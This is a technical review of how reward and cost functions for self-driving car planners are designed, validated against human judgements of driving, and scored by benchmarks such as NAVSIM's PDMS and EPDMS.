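G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

G is the total reward for a drive. Take a reward of 1 point per kilometre, a 10 km trip and a collision penalty of 100. Staying parked earns 0, arriving earns 10 and crashing halfway earns 5 − 100 = −95, so:

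0 = 10p − 95(1 − p), which gives p = 95/105, or about 0.905

That is 9.5 successful trips for every crash, or one crash per 100 km, counting the 5 km driven before the crash. A car that crashes less often than this scores higher by driving than by staying parked. If the crash penalty were below 5, driving would score higher even if the car were certain to crash halfway.

For this simple reward, the break-even distance in kilometres equals the penalty, whatever the length of the trip. A penalty of 100 is less severe than it looks beside a reward of 1 per kilometre, because the reward for 100 km of travel offsets one crash.

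One of the two reward functions that passed the earlier test was for crossing a junction. It gives a total of 0.8 for arriving, −1 for staying parked until time runs out, and −10.1 for crashing. Crossing and staying parked have equal expected reward when the probability of arriving is 0.83, which on a 20 m path means one crash every 110 m. The other function, whose crash penalty rises with the square of the speed at impact, breaks even at one crash per 1.02 km.

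Knox and colleagues used US crash statistics to roughly estimate that a drunk driver aged 16 or 17 crashes about once per 2,000 km. None of the nine reward functions requires safer driving than that. In the 10 km example, the penalty would have to rise from 100 to about 2,000 to match the drunk teenager. To match a sober one, it would have to exceed 70,000, since the estimate assumes that drinking multiplies the crash risk by 37.

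The comparison is a little unfair to the two better functions. Both were for tasks a few dozen metres long, mostly at junctions, where crashes are more likely than on an average stretch of road. The human figures also cover only crashes reported to the police. But neither difference comes close to explaining a 2,000-fold gap.

Some researchers might argue that training requires low crash penalties. A car that starts out driving badly will crash constantly, and if the penalty for each crash is high, it may correctly learn not to move, and then never improve. Knox and colleagues reply that the right penalty for a beginner is too low for a competent driver, so a penalty chosen to get training started should not define the task. Engineers could start with a car that already drives reasonably well, or raise a small penalty to its true value as the car improves. This answers the objection in principle,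 but Knox and colleagues leave a practical demonstration to future work. The objection is also weaker for a planner that learned its cost function from recordings, because it never has to crash to learn.

The true value is harder to determine. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every outcome in money, since governments already put a price on small changes in the risk of death. The US Department of Transportation's figure in 2020 was $11.6 million per life. If a kilometre of travel were worth $1, the break-even point would be one death per 11.6 million km.

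Even when outcomes are valued in money, designers must still choose how to measure them. Suppose the reward is proportional to the share of the route completed. A taxi that always drops its passengers halfway earns the same reward as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. The researchers say they would much rather use the second taxi for their own commutes.

### Rewards for staying in the lane centre

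Reward shaping means adding rewards for behaviour that usually leads to good results, so that a car in training gets some feedback before it has completed a trip. Knox and colleagues found it in 13 of the 19 papers, and arguably in two more. Researchers rewarded overtaking and penalised any steering away from straight ahead, and one paper penalised having the turn signal on. Such terms are still in use. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey of work in CARLA, lists rewards for pointing along the lane and for smooth steering among the common ones.

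Rewarding a car for staying near the centre of its lane discourages it from leaving the centre even when a good driver would, for example to give a cyclist more room. Good drivers are usually near the centre, but being there benefits nobody in itself. The team behind the racing game reported that their car always tried to stay in the centre of the track, which kept it off the fastest line. The toy cost function's penalty for crossing the centre line has the same weakness, because it applies regardless of oncoming traffic.

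Any term in the objective can conflict with safety. For example, a penalty for fuel use discourages accelerating, even to escape a collision. Knox and colleagues respond that people do want to save fuel. With the right weights, a car would burn a little more fuel to avoid a crash, and the overall result would be better. Staying in the lane centre is different, because a car that gives up safety for it gains nothing that anybody wanted.

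There is a safe way to shape a reward. The designer gives every situation a value Φ and pays the car only for changes in it:

shaped reward = original reward + γ × Φ(next situation) − Φ(current situation)

Here γ is the discount factor, which is 1 if later rewards count in full. Let Φ be minus the distance from the lane centre in metres, and let γ be 1. A car that moves out by a metre to pass the van loses a point, then regains it on returning, so the manoeuvre has no net effect on its reward. An ordinary lane-centre reward would penalise the car for every moment it spent away from the centre. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) prove in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* that, for tasks without a time limit, this kind of shaping never changes how a reward ranks drives that start from the same conditions. Eight of the 10 papers that Knox and colleagues examined closely used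 shaping, but none kept it separate from the true reward or offered such a guarantee.

### Grading a whole ranking

Comparing two drives gives a pass or a fail. Muslimani and colleagues turned the comparison into a score by having a person rank several drives and counting the pairs on which the reward agrees. If there are no ties:

alignment coefficient = (pairs in agreement − pairs in disagreement) / all pairs

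The score runs from −1 for a reversed ranking to 1 for an identical one. For the van, suppose people put the wide pass first, waiting second and squeezing past last. With the delay weight at 1, the toy cost function scores as follows:

| Line weight | Clearance weight | Ranking by cost, best first | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | wide, close, wait | 0.33 |
| 11 | 10 | close, wait, wide | −1 |
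| 20 | 10 | wait, close, wide | −0.33 |
| 4 | 20 | wide, wait, close | 1 |

With weights of 4 and 10, the car passes wide, as people want, and a test of its driving would show no error. The score of 0.33 reflects an error lower in the ranking. If a skip on the far side of the road left no room for a wide pass, the car would squeeze past the van instead of waiting.

Muslimani and colleagues tested whether the score helps engineers. They asked 11 people with experience of reinforcement learning to choose between pairs of reward functions for a small grid-world game about finding food and water. Participants picked the function that trained the better player in 65% of choices when they saw only the formulas, and in 93% when they also saw the score. The ranking came from the game's own performance measure, so the study doesn't show how well the score works with people's judgements of driving,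 which are less consistent.

Engineers have started using the score to screen rewards written by AI. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) describes a system in which a language model writes many reward functions for a racing game. The system discards the ones that agree least with stored preferences, then trains cars on the rest.

A result from September 2026 suggests that such rewards go wrong when they must balance competing aims. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) asked a language model to write rewards for self-driving cars in simulated highway traffic. They compared the resulting rankings of 500 drives with those of a hand-written reward. When the aim was to maximise average speed, a description of the aim was enough to produce agreement scores of 0.94 to 1.00. When the aim was to balance speed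 against safe gaps, the scores were 0.17 to 0.27, even though one of the descriptions came from the hand-written reward's code.

The researchers also tried learning the weights by having a language model compare pairs of imagined drives and fitting the weights to its choices. For the balance of speed and gaps, this was no better, scoring between −0.03 and 0.20. With three runs per method, the small differences mean little, but the contrast between the two aims is large. Getting a trade-off right seems much harder than naming a goal, and most disagreements about driving are over trade-offs.

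### Do the checks work on learned costs?

Knox and colleagues argue that nobody should trust a learned reward in a car without testing it, and they propose their checks as a partial test. Abouelazm and colleagues found no other method for validating driving rewards in the literature. They say the checks are hard to apply by hand, especially the search for loopholes, and call for an automatic version.

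Comparing pairs of drives carries over best to learned costs because it needs only the total cost of each drive, so it works even on a neural network that nobody can interpret. Learned costs usually cover only a few seconds, so the choice between crashing and staying parked has to be replaced with a shorter one, such as clipping a van or stopping behind it. This comparison is useful because recordings of human driving contain hardly any collisions. However, the check should cover the whole planner. In TreeIRL, for example, hand-written rules handle most collision avoidance, so a bad ranking by the learned scorer might never affect how the car drives.

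The break-even calculation carries over less well to learned cost functions. Suppose a learned function gives a safe pass a cost of 0, waiting 1 and a collision 10. Attempting the pass is then worthwhile if the chance of a collision is below 1 in 10. Squaring the costs gives 0, 1 and 100, which moves the break-even point to 1 in 100. Both versions rank the outcomes in the same order, so human choices between drives with known outcomes cannot show which is right. In maximum-entropy learning, the size of the gaps between costs does have a meaning, but it describes how consistently drivers choose one path over another, not how much risk they accept.

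Engineers can look for shaping, such as a penalty for leaving the lane centre, directly in the terms of a cost function that is a weighted sum. When the cost function is a network that outputs a single number, they can only search for scenes in which the car stays in the lane centre when it shouldn't.

### Similar weights, different driving

To find out whether a learning method works, researchers often invent a user with known weights and see how well the method recovers them. Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023), at Delft University of Technology, reviewed the usual ways of measuring this in *Do we use the Right Measure?* and found that they can badly mislead. Some studies compare the weights themselves, often by the angle between them:

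alignment = (learned weights · user's weights) / (length of learned weights × length of user's weights)

A value of 1 means the weights have identical proportions. In other studies, the robot acts on the learned weights, and the researchers add up the reward the user would give the result.

The van example shows how alignment and measurements of driving can each fail. Suppose the user's weight for crossing the line is 4, and two methods estimate it as 7.9 and 8.1, with the other weights correct. Both estimates have an alignment of 0.96, but with 7.9 the car passes wide, as the user wants, and with 8.1 it squeezes past. Measuring the driving would reveal this difference and give 7.9 a perfect result. But a perfect result in one scene may not carry over to the next. Line weights of 1 and 7 both fitted a driver who passed the parked van, but they led to different driving once the van was about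 to leave.

Wilde and Alonso-Mora prove that, in the worst case, weights arbitrarily close to the user's can still result in any amount of lost reward, and a near-perfect result in one scene guarantees nothing about the result in another.

Worst cases may be rare, so they also ran simulations, including one of driving, with weights for speed, lane position, heading and distance from another vehicle. The correlation between alignment and the user's reward averaged 0.45, but ranged from −0.39 to 0.96 depending on the user and the scene. The correlation between rewards in different scenes averaged 0.48. The rank correlation was higher, at 0.76, so weights that did better than others in one scene often did better elsewhere too. The researchers drew all the weights at random, and a good learning method would probably produce weights closer to the user's. Even so, the results are a good reason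 to test a learned cost in many scenes.

### Learning a cost from pass-or-fail tests

Car makers already keep collections of such scenes, each with conditions that the car must meet. Engineers normally adjust the cost function until the car passes. Fischer, Werling and colleagues, from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology and BMW, automate this adjustment in *Test-Driven Inverse Reinforcement Learning Using Scenario-Based Testing*. Their method needs no recordings of expert driving, but it must run the planner in simulation.

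Each test produces a number f that is zero or more if the car passes. For a limit on acceleration, for example, f is the limit minus the highest acceleration in the drive. The method treats the probability of passing as 1/(1 + exp(−f)), which rises steeply around the threshold and then levels off. Passing one test by a large margin therefore does little to make up for failing another. The algorithm repeatedly tries small random changes to the weights and tends to keep those that raise the probability of passing the tests. It also gives more importance to any test the car is still failing.

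The researchers tried this on a simulated car following another on a single-lane road. They set four weights by hand, generated 40 drives with them, and turned each drive into two tests, one for the final gap and one for the final speed. Training on half the drives raised the share of tests passed from 47.5% to 100% on those drives and from 55% to 100% on the rest. In a second experiment, they took six tests from three recordings of real traffic. The learned weights passed all six, and 24 of 30 tests from other recordings. Since the tests came from different drivers, perhaps no single set of weights could have passed them all.

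The learned cost function scored perfectly in simulation, even though its weight on jerk, relative to its weight on speed, was about 40 times as high as in the cost function that had generated the tests. None of the tests measured jerk, so nothing in training constrained that weight. The learned cost function might therefore produce noticeably different driving in a scene where smoothness matters, and these tests would not detect the difference.

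### Finding the scenes where a cost fails

If results in one scene are such a poor guide to the next, the choice of scenes matters a great deal. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) describes a method in which a computer chooses them. An engineer sets weights that work in a few scenes. The computer treats these weights as evidence of what the engineer wants, works out which other weights fit that evidence, and proposes the scene that would best narrow them down. The engineer then revises the weights to suit the new scene, and the process repeats.

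They tested the method on a simplified merging task with a weighted sum of six features. With simulated engineers, it found good weights faster than choosing random scenes or the most crowded ones. Some of the most useful scenes looked easy. In one, the car crashed on a road with only two other vehicles. Crowded scenes tended to repeat problems the engineer had already fixed.

The researchers then asked 14 robotics experts from their own university to design rewards for the task. They judged the results by counting violations of seven criteria, including collisions, leaving the road and stopping. The experts' rewards led to the fewest violations when the computer had chosen the scenes.

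In the scenes the experts rated worst, the car often broke none of the seven criteria, so searching for violations, though it may seem simpler, would overlook many of them. In several of these scenes, the car narrowly missed another vehicle. Tailgating also satisfies all seven criteria.

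## Studies of how people judge driving

People may not agree on the ranking assumed in the parked van example, which put the wide pass first, waiting second and squeezing past last. One person's ranking may also depend on whether they imagine riding in the car or meeting it on the road. How well a cost function can match human judgement therefore depends partly on how much people agree with each other.

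### The Reasonable Crowd

Helou, Dusi and colleagues at Motional measured this agreement in *The Reasonable Crowd* (2021). They built 92 simulated traffic scenarios and 576 drives through them. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, 65 people watched 3D-rendered videos of two drives through the same scenario and picked the more reasonable one. The participants compared 1,682 pairs, averaging about 24 answers per pair. All 65 had driven more than 20,000 miles in North America and had passed a test on easy pairs, so they may agree with each other more than drivers in general would.

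The researchers made most of the drives flawed on purpose, because a planner sometimes has only flawed options. The car broke an average of 4 of their 14 driving rules per drive, most often by leaving its lane or getting too close to another vehicle. The scenarios were simple, with sunny weather, two small maps, and no traffic lights, stop signs or bicycles. Other road users never reacted to the car. Viewers find speed and comfort hard to judge from a video, so their answers are better evidence of where people want a car to go than of how smoothly they want it to drive.

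On 763 of the pairs (45%), more than 90% of the annotators gave the same answer. On 180 pairs (11%), they split 60–40 or closer. To get a single answer for each pair, the researchers used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every drive a strength s:

P(people prefer A to B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

The drive with the higher strength counts as the more reasonable one. The median annotator agreed with these combined answers 84.1% of the time.

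Helou and colleagues then trained several models to predict the combined answers from how badly each drive broke each of the 14 rules. One of them, logistic regression, is the familiar weighted sum of sub-costs, fitted to preference pairs instead of demonstrations:

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(cost(A) − cost(B)))

This is the maximum-entropy formula with only two candidates. With the toy cost function and W at 4, passing wide has a cost of 6 and squeezing past has a cost of 8, so the formula predicts that 88% of people prefer the wide pass.

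On scenarios left out of training, the weighted sum matched the combined answers on 79.1% of pairs, and a random forest matched them on 82.3%. A random forest takes a vote among many decision trees and is much harder to interpret than a weighted sum.

### What 84% agreement means for a learned cost

It is tempting to treat 84% as the highest score a learned cost could get, but that depends on what it has to predict.

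Based on the published spread of agreement, a cost function that uses no information about the individual can correctly predict a randomly chosen person's answers at most roughly 83% of the time. It does best by always giving the majority's answer, so its accuracy is limited by how often people agree with the majority.

A cost function could in principle score 100% on this test, which was to predict the annotators' combined answers. Half of the annotators themselves scored above 84%. But some of the combined answers are partly due to chance. If 55% of all drivers preferred one drive, a majority of a 24-person panel would prefer the other about a quarter of the time. Even a cost function that perfectly captured the views of drivers in general would therefore get some close pairs wrong.

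Scores broken down by the size of the majority are more informative. The rulebook in the last column is a prioritized set of rules that experts wrote without seeing the data.

| Share of annotators in the majority | Pairs | Random forest | Weighted sum | Rulebook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 180 | 60.9% | 54.3% | 57.4% |
| 60–70% | 146 | 65.2% | 65.3% | 66.2% |
| 70–80% | 325 | 75.7% | 70.6% | 72.4% |
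| 80–90% | 268 | 82.7% | 80.8% | 75.4% |
| 90–100% | 763 | 93.3% | 90.4% | 86.8% |

All three do badly where people are divided, but those errors are less serious than the ones in the bottom row, where more than 90% of the annotators agreed. By a rough count from these figures, about a quarter of the rulebook's errors were on pairs with that level of agreement. An overall score of 80% doesn't show whether a learned cost is making most of its mistakes on close calls or getting obvious cases wrong.

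It also does not show how serious the mistakes are. In one pair of drives, the car hits a pedestrian in one and a vehicle in the other. Of 34 annotators, 29 thought hitting the vehicle was more reasonable. The other five may not have realised what they were watching, since collisions were not always clear in the videos. Both the weighted sum and the random forest ranked the drive that hit the pedestrian as better, although about 14% of the pairs available for training included a collision.

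### Rulebooks

A rulebook can prevent that kind of mistake. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues developed the idea at the self-driving company nuTonomy, in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019). Each rule gives a drive a violation score, which is zero if the drive complies. In an example from *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2021), a car that strays 1 m into the next lane could score 1 m on the rule about staying in lane.

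The rulebook compares two drives on the highest-priority rule first. The drive with the lower violation score on that rule ranks higher, and the next rule matters only if the two drives tie.

Three rules could apply to the parked van: keep 1 m of clearance, stay on your own side of the centre line, and make progress rather than get stuck behind an obstacle. Passing wide breaks only the lane rule, by 1 m, and waiting breaks only the progress rule. Squeezing past breaks the clearance and lane rules by half a metre each.

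| Priority, highest first | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| Clearance, progress, lane | wide, wait, close |
| Clearance, lane, progress | wait, wide, close |
| Progress, clearance, lane | wide, close, wait |
| Progress, lane, clearance | close, wide, wait |

The first row gives the ranking people were supposed to have. With the priorities in the second row, the car would stay behind the van until the van moved, because no delay would justify crossing the line.

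A rulebook can also leave the order of two rules open. If progress comes first and the other two rules have no order between them, both ways of passing rank above waiting, but neither ranks above the other. Censi and colleagues see this as an advantage because a regulator could set the priorities that matter to the public and leave the rest to developers.

The rulebook that Helou and colleagues tested put collisions with pedestrians at the top, so it could never rank hitting a pedestrian above hitting a car. It left 118 of the 1,682 pairs unranked, and the researchers used a small decision tree to settle those. The rulebook and tree together matched the crowd on 78.4% of pairs, about the same as the weighted sum. Writing the priorities by hand therefore barely reduced agreement, at least with 14 rules and simple roads. Setting priorities by hand would be much harder with more rules, since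 14 rules already have 91 pairwise relations to settle.

Strict priorities also cause errors. In one pair, the car either drives very close to a vehicle on its right or strays slightly onto the wrong side of the road. The rulebook ranked straying as worse, but all 14 annotators preferred it. This resembles the choice between squeezing past the van and passing wide. Unlike a weighted sum, a strict rulebook can't accept a small violation of a higher rule to avoid a large violation of a lower one. Helou and colleagues suggest ignoring violations of a higher rule if they are below some threshold, which could be learned from people's answers.

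### Why the right priorities depend on the scene

In *ScenicRules*, Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) compared a newer rulebook with the same crowd's answers. They sorted 19 rules into groups, such as safety-critical rules and rules that make the car predictable to others, and gave each group a priority. They left out the rules on progress and comfort because the dataset was unsuitable for testing them. The rulebook matched the crowd's answers on 80.9% of pairs, or 81.8% after the researchers tuned settings such as the minimum clearance.

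Agreement rose to between 85% and 86% when Chang and colleagues let the priorities differ between scenarios, while always keeping the safety-critical rules first. In one scenario, several pedestrians come close to the car. The standard rulebook ranks an evasive manoeuvre, such as a lane change, above holding course because it leaves more clearance. Most annotators preferred the car to hold its course rather than swerve abruptly. Chang and colleagues explain this preference by responsibility, since the pedestrians had closed the gap. For this scenario, the adjusted rulebook ranks predictability above extra clearance.

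Annotators reacted similarly to another drive from Helou and colleagues, in which the car changed lanes to stay further from a pedestrian who was off the road. None of the 14 annotators preferred it. A cost function that only measures distance cannot account for who caused a gap, whatever its clearance weight.

The improvement to 85–86% is probably somewhat overstated, because Chang and colleagues fitted each scenario's priorities to people's answers for that same scenario. With about 18 pairs per scenario and 24 possible orders for the four groups below the safety-critical one, an order will sometimes fit best by chance. A planner on the road would also have to choose suitable priorities for scenes that nobody has labelled.

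Chang and colleagues attribute much of the original 20% disagreement to differences between people. That is only partly right, because people largely agreed on many of the pairs that the earlier rulebook got wrong. Changing the priorities also removed about a quarter of the newer rulebook's errors, if the improvement is real.

Agreement with the crowd is also weak evidence that a rulebook's choices are made for the right reasons. When the researchers changed how the rulebook determines whether another vehicle is in front or to one side, its choice changed in only 23 pairs, but the rule that decided the choice changed in 251. Overall agreement rose by less than one percentage point.

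### Do people want a car that drives as they do?

Unlike the Mechanical Turk annotators, who were choosing for a car they would never ride in, the students studied by Basu and colleagues judged the driving as virtual passengers. They preferred a more defensive style than their own, but this preference was statistically clear in only two of the four driving tasks, one with lane changes in traffic and one with a left turn at a junction.

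In another task, the car had to change lanes because the vehicle ahead slowed down. Several students had driven more cautiously here than the experiment's "defensive" car, and some disliked their own caution when they rode as passengers. One complained that the car left more room than they would have, although it was repeating their own driving. So making human demonstrations more defensive is not a safe general rule.

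In each task, 80% to 93% of the students preferred the driving style they believed was closest to their own. However, the defensiveness of that style correlated only weakly (0.40) with how they actually drove. They could choose only among the styles offered, so the study cannot show which style they would have liked best.

Later research has not settled the question. A study from Porsche, Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, cites two papers in which drivers preferred a style like their own and two in which they preferred a more defensive one. The researchers avoid the problem by learning from people's reactions to the car's driving. They used a system that controls only speed, slowing for bends and lower speed limits, while the driver steers and can press a pedal to correct it. After each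 drive, the system updates its plan for the places where the driver stepped in:

new speed = (planned speed + driver's speed) / 2

If the car planned to take a bend at 50 km/h and the driver braked to 40 km/h, the car plans 45 km/h for the next drive. The system makes only half the driver's correction because people tend to overreact when they correct a car. Like the takeover method of Ren and colleagues, it also starts the change earlier than the driver did, here by up to three seconds.

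The researchers tested this with 43 regular users of driver assistance, who repeatedly drove the same route in a simulator. Drivers were more satisfied with the version that learned than with the one that didn't, and they intervened less often. Fewer interventions are almost guaranteed when a car adjusts its driving towards what the driver did, so the rise in satisfaction is the more useful result. This result applies to speed on a familiar route, where the person is still responsible for the driving, and may not carry over to a passenger in a robotaxi.

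Earlier work cited by Schwager and colleagues found that drivers consistently intervened at particular places, such as a few bends on their commute, but not at similar places elsewhere. This pattern, like the differences between Basu's tasks, suggests that a person's preferences are hard to capture with one set of weights.

### How beliefs about the car change people's answers

Whether squeezing past the van seems reasonable also depends on how precisely people think the car can steer. With the toy cost function and W at 4, squeezing past costs 8 and waiting costs 12. Suppose that hitting the van adds 100, and that two people with the same values watch the same video. One thinks the car would hit the van once in 100 attempts, so they expect squeezing past to cost 9 and prefer it to waiting. The other thinks it would happen once in 10 attempts, so they expect a cost of 18 and prefer waiting.

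Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, tested whether such beliefs affect preference labels. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains an AI system on people's preferences.) They recruited 259 people online and randomly assigned them to three groups. One group first watched a video of a simulated car driving well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and the third watched neither. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of videos. In each pair, both drives were legal, but one was faster and left less room for error than the other.

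Each group had 46 people after attention checks and balancing. Those who had seen the crash chose the safer drives more often than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. Ignoring ties, a random person from the crash group would have a more cautious average than a random person from the good-driving group about 66% of the time. Neither group differed significantly from the people who had watched no introductory video. The analysis used only answers that people gave with extreme confidence, so it does not show how beliefs affect hesitant answers, which might be easier to sway.

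A single video can therefore shift the labels that a cost function learns from, even if the drives stay the same. Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing labellers a representative sample of the car's current driving. In a simulated grid world with cliffs, they found that training usually went better when labels reflected correct beliefs about the learner's control. When the learner moved at random half the time, labels that accounted for the random moves led to an average score of −7.36, compared with −8.45 for labels that assumed perfect control. But when it moved at random only 10% of the time, labels that assumed perfect control worked better.

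Expectations may also change how a ride feels. In *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* (2025), people rode in a simulated car that drove towards a pedestrian in a calm or a dynamic style. One participant, who had been told about the dynamic style, felt that a run was more aggressive than an earlier one and was surprised to learn that the two were identical. This was only one person's reaction, but it suggests that researchers need to be careful about what they tell passengers beforehand.

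### Passengers and other road users

A passenger who is happy with a manoeuvre may be sitting in a car that annoys everyone behind it. Landolfi and Dragan (2018), in *Social Cohesion in Autonomous Driving*, asked the same people to judge a car from both positions. Their car has an extra cost for behaving differently from the traffic around it:

extra cost = difference from the group's average behaviour / variance within the group

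The more uniformly the other drivers behave, the more strongly the car follows them. If everyone ahead swerves at the same spot, it swerves too, even if it has not detected an obstacle. But it also follows them if they all take the wrong motorway exit.

In two small surveys, people watched videos of this car and an ordinary one in simple simulated scenes. The published statistics imply 12 people per survey. The first survey included a scene in which the ordinary car crashed into a stalled vehicle it could not see, and most people preferred the car that followed others. The researchers then repeated the survey without that scene, collecting new ratings of the remaining three: making way for an ambulance, speeding along with the traffic and taking the wrong exit. This time, 83% would rather ride in the car that followed others, and 91% would rather share the road with it.

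The results were nearly the same whether people imagined riding in the car or sharing the road with it, although one person wanted to ride in the ordinary car and share the road with the other one. Because people were only watching a video, they would not have felt the delay caused by the wrong exit or been stuck behind a slow car. They also preferred the car that kept up with speeding traffic, so a planner that satisfied them could fail a legal test.

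Other road users have concerns that a passenger may not notice. *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025) reports comments from drivers who interacted with automated cars. One wrote that a car "didn't know what he wanted to do", though the same hesitation might seem like caution to someone inside it. Another complained of abrupt changes in speed. Several responded by keeping more distance or letting the automated car go first.

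People may also treat a car differently just because it is automated. In the survey *Analysis of safety risks in mixed driving of manual and automatic vehicles* (2025), pedestrians answered more cautiously about automated vehicles than about manually driven ones in most scenarios. Pedestrians may not act as they answered, but if they do, a gap that seems generous with a human driver might feel too small with an automated one.

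### Judging with hindsight

Someone who watches a whole drive knows how it ended, but the planner had to act without knowing. If a car passes close to a parked van and the van's door stays shut, the video shows a quick, uneventful pass, even though the door could have opened. Braking for a child who could have run out looks needless when the child stays on the pavement.

Many methods that learn from preferences assume that people judge only what happened in the video. The experiment by Dandekar and colleagues is evidence against this, because people's beliefs about the car changed their answers even though none of the drives they compared ended badly. People seem to give some weight to what could have gone wrong. But neither this experiment nor *The Reasonable Crowd* compared people who saw the ending with people who saw only the moments before the decision, so the size of any hindsight effect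 is unknown.

Automatic judgements can have the same problem. Xiao and colleagues propose failing a drive if their software can find an alternative drive that breaks the rules less. This tests the planner's decision fairly only if the planner could have chosen the better drive without knowing what other people were about to do.

Perception errors raise a similar problem. If a car brakes for an obstacle that isn't there, people will rightly judge the braking unreasonable. But training the cost function on that judgement could make the planner brake less for real obstacles, unless the training data include the false obstacle it was reacting to.

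### Differences between places

Standards of reasonable driving also vary from place to place. Censi and colleagues mention a Boston habit, the "Massachusetts left", that surprises outsiders, and Landolfi and Dragan imagine a city where everyone drives 20 mph over the limit on the highway. A rulebook can handle some of this variation by adding local rules to a shared set. Censi and colleagues suggest learning quantities such as the minimum clearance from local data, while ranking the safety rules highest so that bad data can't override them.

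*The Reasonable Crowd* cannot show how much these differences matter, because all of its annotators had experience of driving in North America. Its rulebook and the one by Chang and colleagues were both tested on those annotators' answers, so their similar scores do not show that either would match the judgements of drivers elsewhere. A company launching in another country could reuse the videos but would need local drivers to judge them.

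## Tests of benchmark scores against human judgement

Researchers comparing dozens of planners cannot ask a panel of drivers to judge every planned path, so they use automatic scores. Some have recently begun to test whether those scores rank driving the way people do.

### How PDMS and EPDMS work

The NAVSIM benchmark tests planners on recordings of trained drivers. A planner receives the sensor data from one moment and plans the next four seconds. Software then moves the ego vehicle along the plan while all other road users repeat their recorded movements. It checks the result against the true positions of objects and lanes, so the collision check includes a parked van even if the planner overlooked it.

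Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *WA-JEPA*, give the formula for the original score as:

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5 × TTC + 5 × EP + 2 × C) / 12

The extended version adds more rules:

EPDMS = NC × DAC × DDC × TLC × (5 × EP + 5 × TTC + 2 × LK + 2 × HC + 2 × EC) / 16

Each sub-score runs from 0 to 1.

| Sub-score | What earns full marks |
|---|---|
| NC (no at-fault collision) | The car causes no collision. Being hit from behind does not count against it. |
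| DAC (drivable area) | No part of the car leaves the drivable area. |
| DDC (driving direction) | The car does not drive against the direction of its lane. Worse violations lose more. |
| TLC (traffic lights) | The car does not cross a stop line on red. |
| EP (ego progress) | The car gets at least as far along the route as a reference planner. |
| TTC (time to collision) | No collision would be imminent if everyone kept their current velocity. |
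| LK (lane keeping) | The car does not stray from its lane for long. |
| C (comfort) | Acceleration, jerk and turning rate stay within limits taken from human driving. |
| HC (history comfort) | The same limits hold when the car's movement before the plan is included. |
| EC (extended comfort) | The car's motion does not change sharply between two related simulation runs. |

If any sub-score in front of the brackets is zero, the total is zero. Inside the brackets, a high sub-score can offset a low one, and most of the disagreement with human judgement comes from this.

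*DriveCritic* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2025) closely examines two of these metrics, lane keeping and progress. A car scores zero for lane keeping if it stays more than half a metre from the lane centre for over two seconds. Its progress score, capped at 1, is the distance it covers divided by the distance covered by the reference planner, which has access to the true scene.

Suppose a car is approaching a parked van. One plan nudges out of the lane for three seconds and keeps up full progress. Another hangs back in the lane and makes 70% of the reference progress. If everything else is perfect, their scores are:

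nudge = (5 × 1 + 5 × 1 + 2 × 0 + 2 × 1 + 2 × 1) / 16 = 14 / 16 = 0.875

hang back = (5 × 0.7 + 5 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 2 × 1) / 16 = 14.5 / 16 = 0.906

Hanging back scores higher than leaving the lane as long as the car makes more than 60% of the reference progress. Leaving the lane therefore lowers the score as much as losing 40% of progress, whatever the reason for leaving it.

The nudge scores much lower if it takes the car into the oncoming lane. If the driving-direction sub-score fell to 0.5, for example, the nudge would score 0.44, which is less than the 0.69 for a car that made no progress.

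### Excusing a rule the human driver broke

EPDMS has a partial remedy, usually called the human filter. If the recorded driver scored 0 on a rule, every plan for that scene gets full marks on it:

adjusted sub-score = 1 if the human's sub-score is 0; otherwise, the plan's own sub-score

The filter covers every sub-score except extended comfort. If the recorded driver also left the lane to pass the van, the nudge scores 1 and hanging back still scores 0.906, so the nudge now ranks higher.

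The filter works only when the recorded driver made the same choice. If that driver waited behind the van, the nudge still scores 0.875, however sensible it was. The filter also applies only to a score of exactly 0, so it makes no allowance when the driver slowed down for a good reason and made 70% of the reference progress. In some scenes it excuses too much. If the driver left the lane to pass a van on the right, a plan that drifts out of the lane for no reason also gets full marks for lane keeping.

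The first official code for EPDMS applied the filter incorrectly. The corrected code recalculates both the multiplied and the averaged parts of the score after filtering. *DriveFuture* (Hong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that the correction raised its planner's score from 86.4 to 89.9 on a scale of 0 to 100. The WA-JEPA paper lists both scores for six planners, with increases of 2.0 to 3.8 points. These increases are larger than the gaps between many leading planners, and they vary enough to change the planners' order. CoWorld-VLA, for example, moved from 0.2 points behind DriveFuture to 0.1 ahead.

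Published comparisons still mix corrected and uncorrected scores. Hong and colleagues list a score of 86.1 for the planner DriveVLA-W0 as corrected, while the WA-JEPA paper lists it as uncorrected. The two papers disagree in the same way about the planner ReCogDrive.

The filter cannot be applied in the second stage of navhard, NAVSIM's harder test set. In that stage, the planner continues from artificial camera views near where its first plan ended. These views have no human recording, so every departure from the lane counts. All 14 planners that Hong and colleagues compare lose at least 30 points on lane keeping between the first stage and the second. DriveFuture falls from 98.7 to 58.3. The second stage also starts cars in more awkward positions, so the missing filter may explain only part of the drop.

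### What human drivers score

Song and colleagues first checked whether the trained drivers in the recordings scored close to full marks on EPDMS, as they should if it reflected expert judgement. The drivers averaged 0.90 on the test recordings, with almost perfect scores on safety but only 0.87 on both lane keeping and progress. In the low-scoring scenes, the researchers found drivers who had moved over to leave room or slowed down out of caution.

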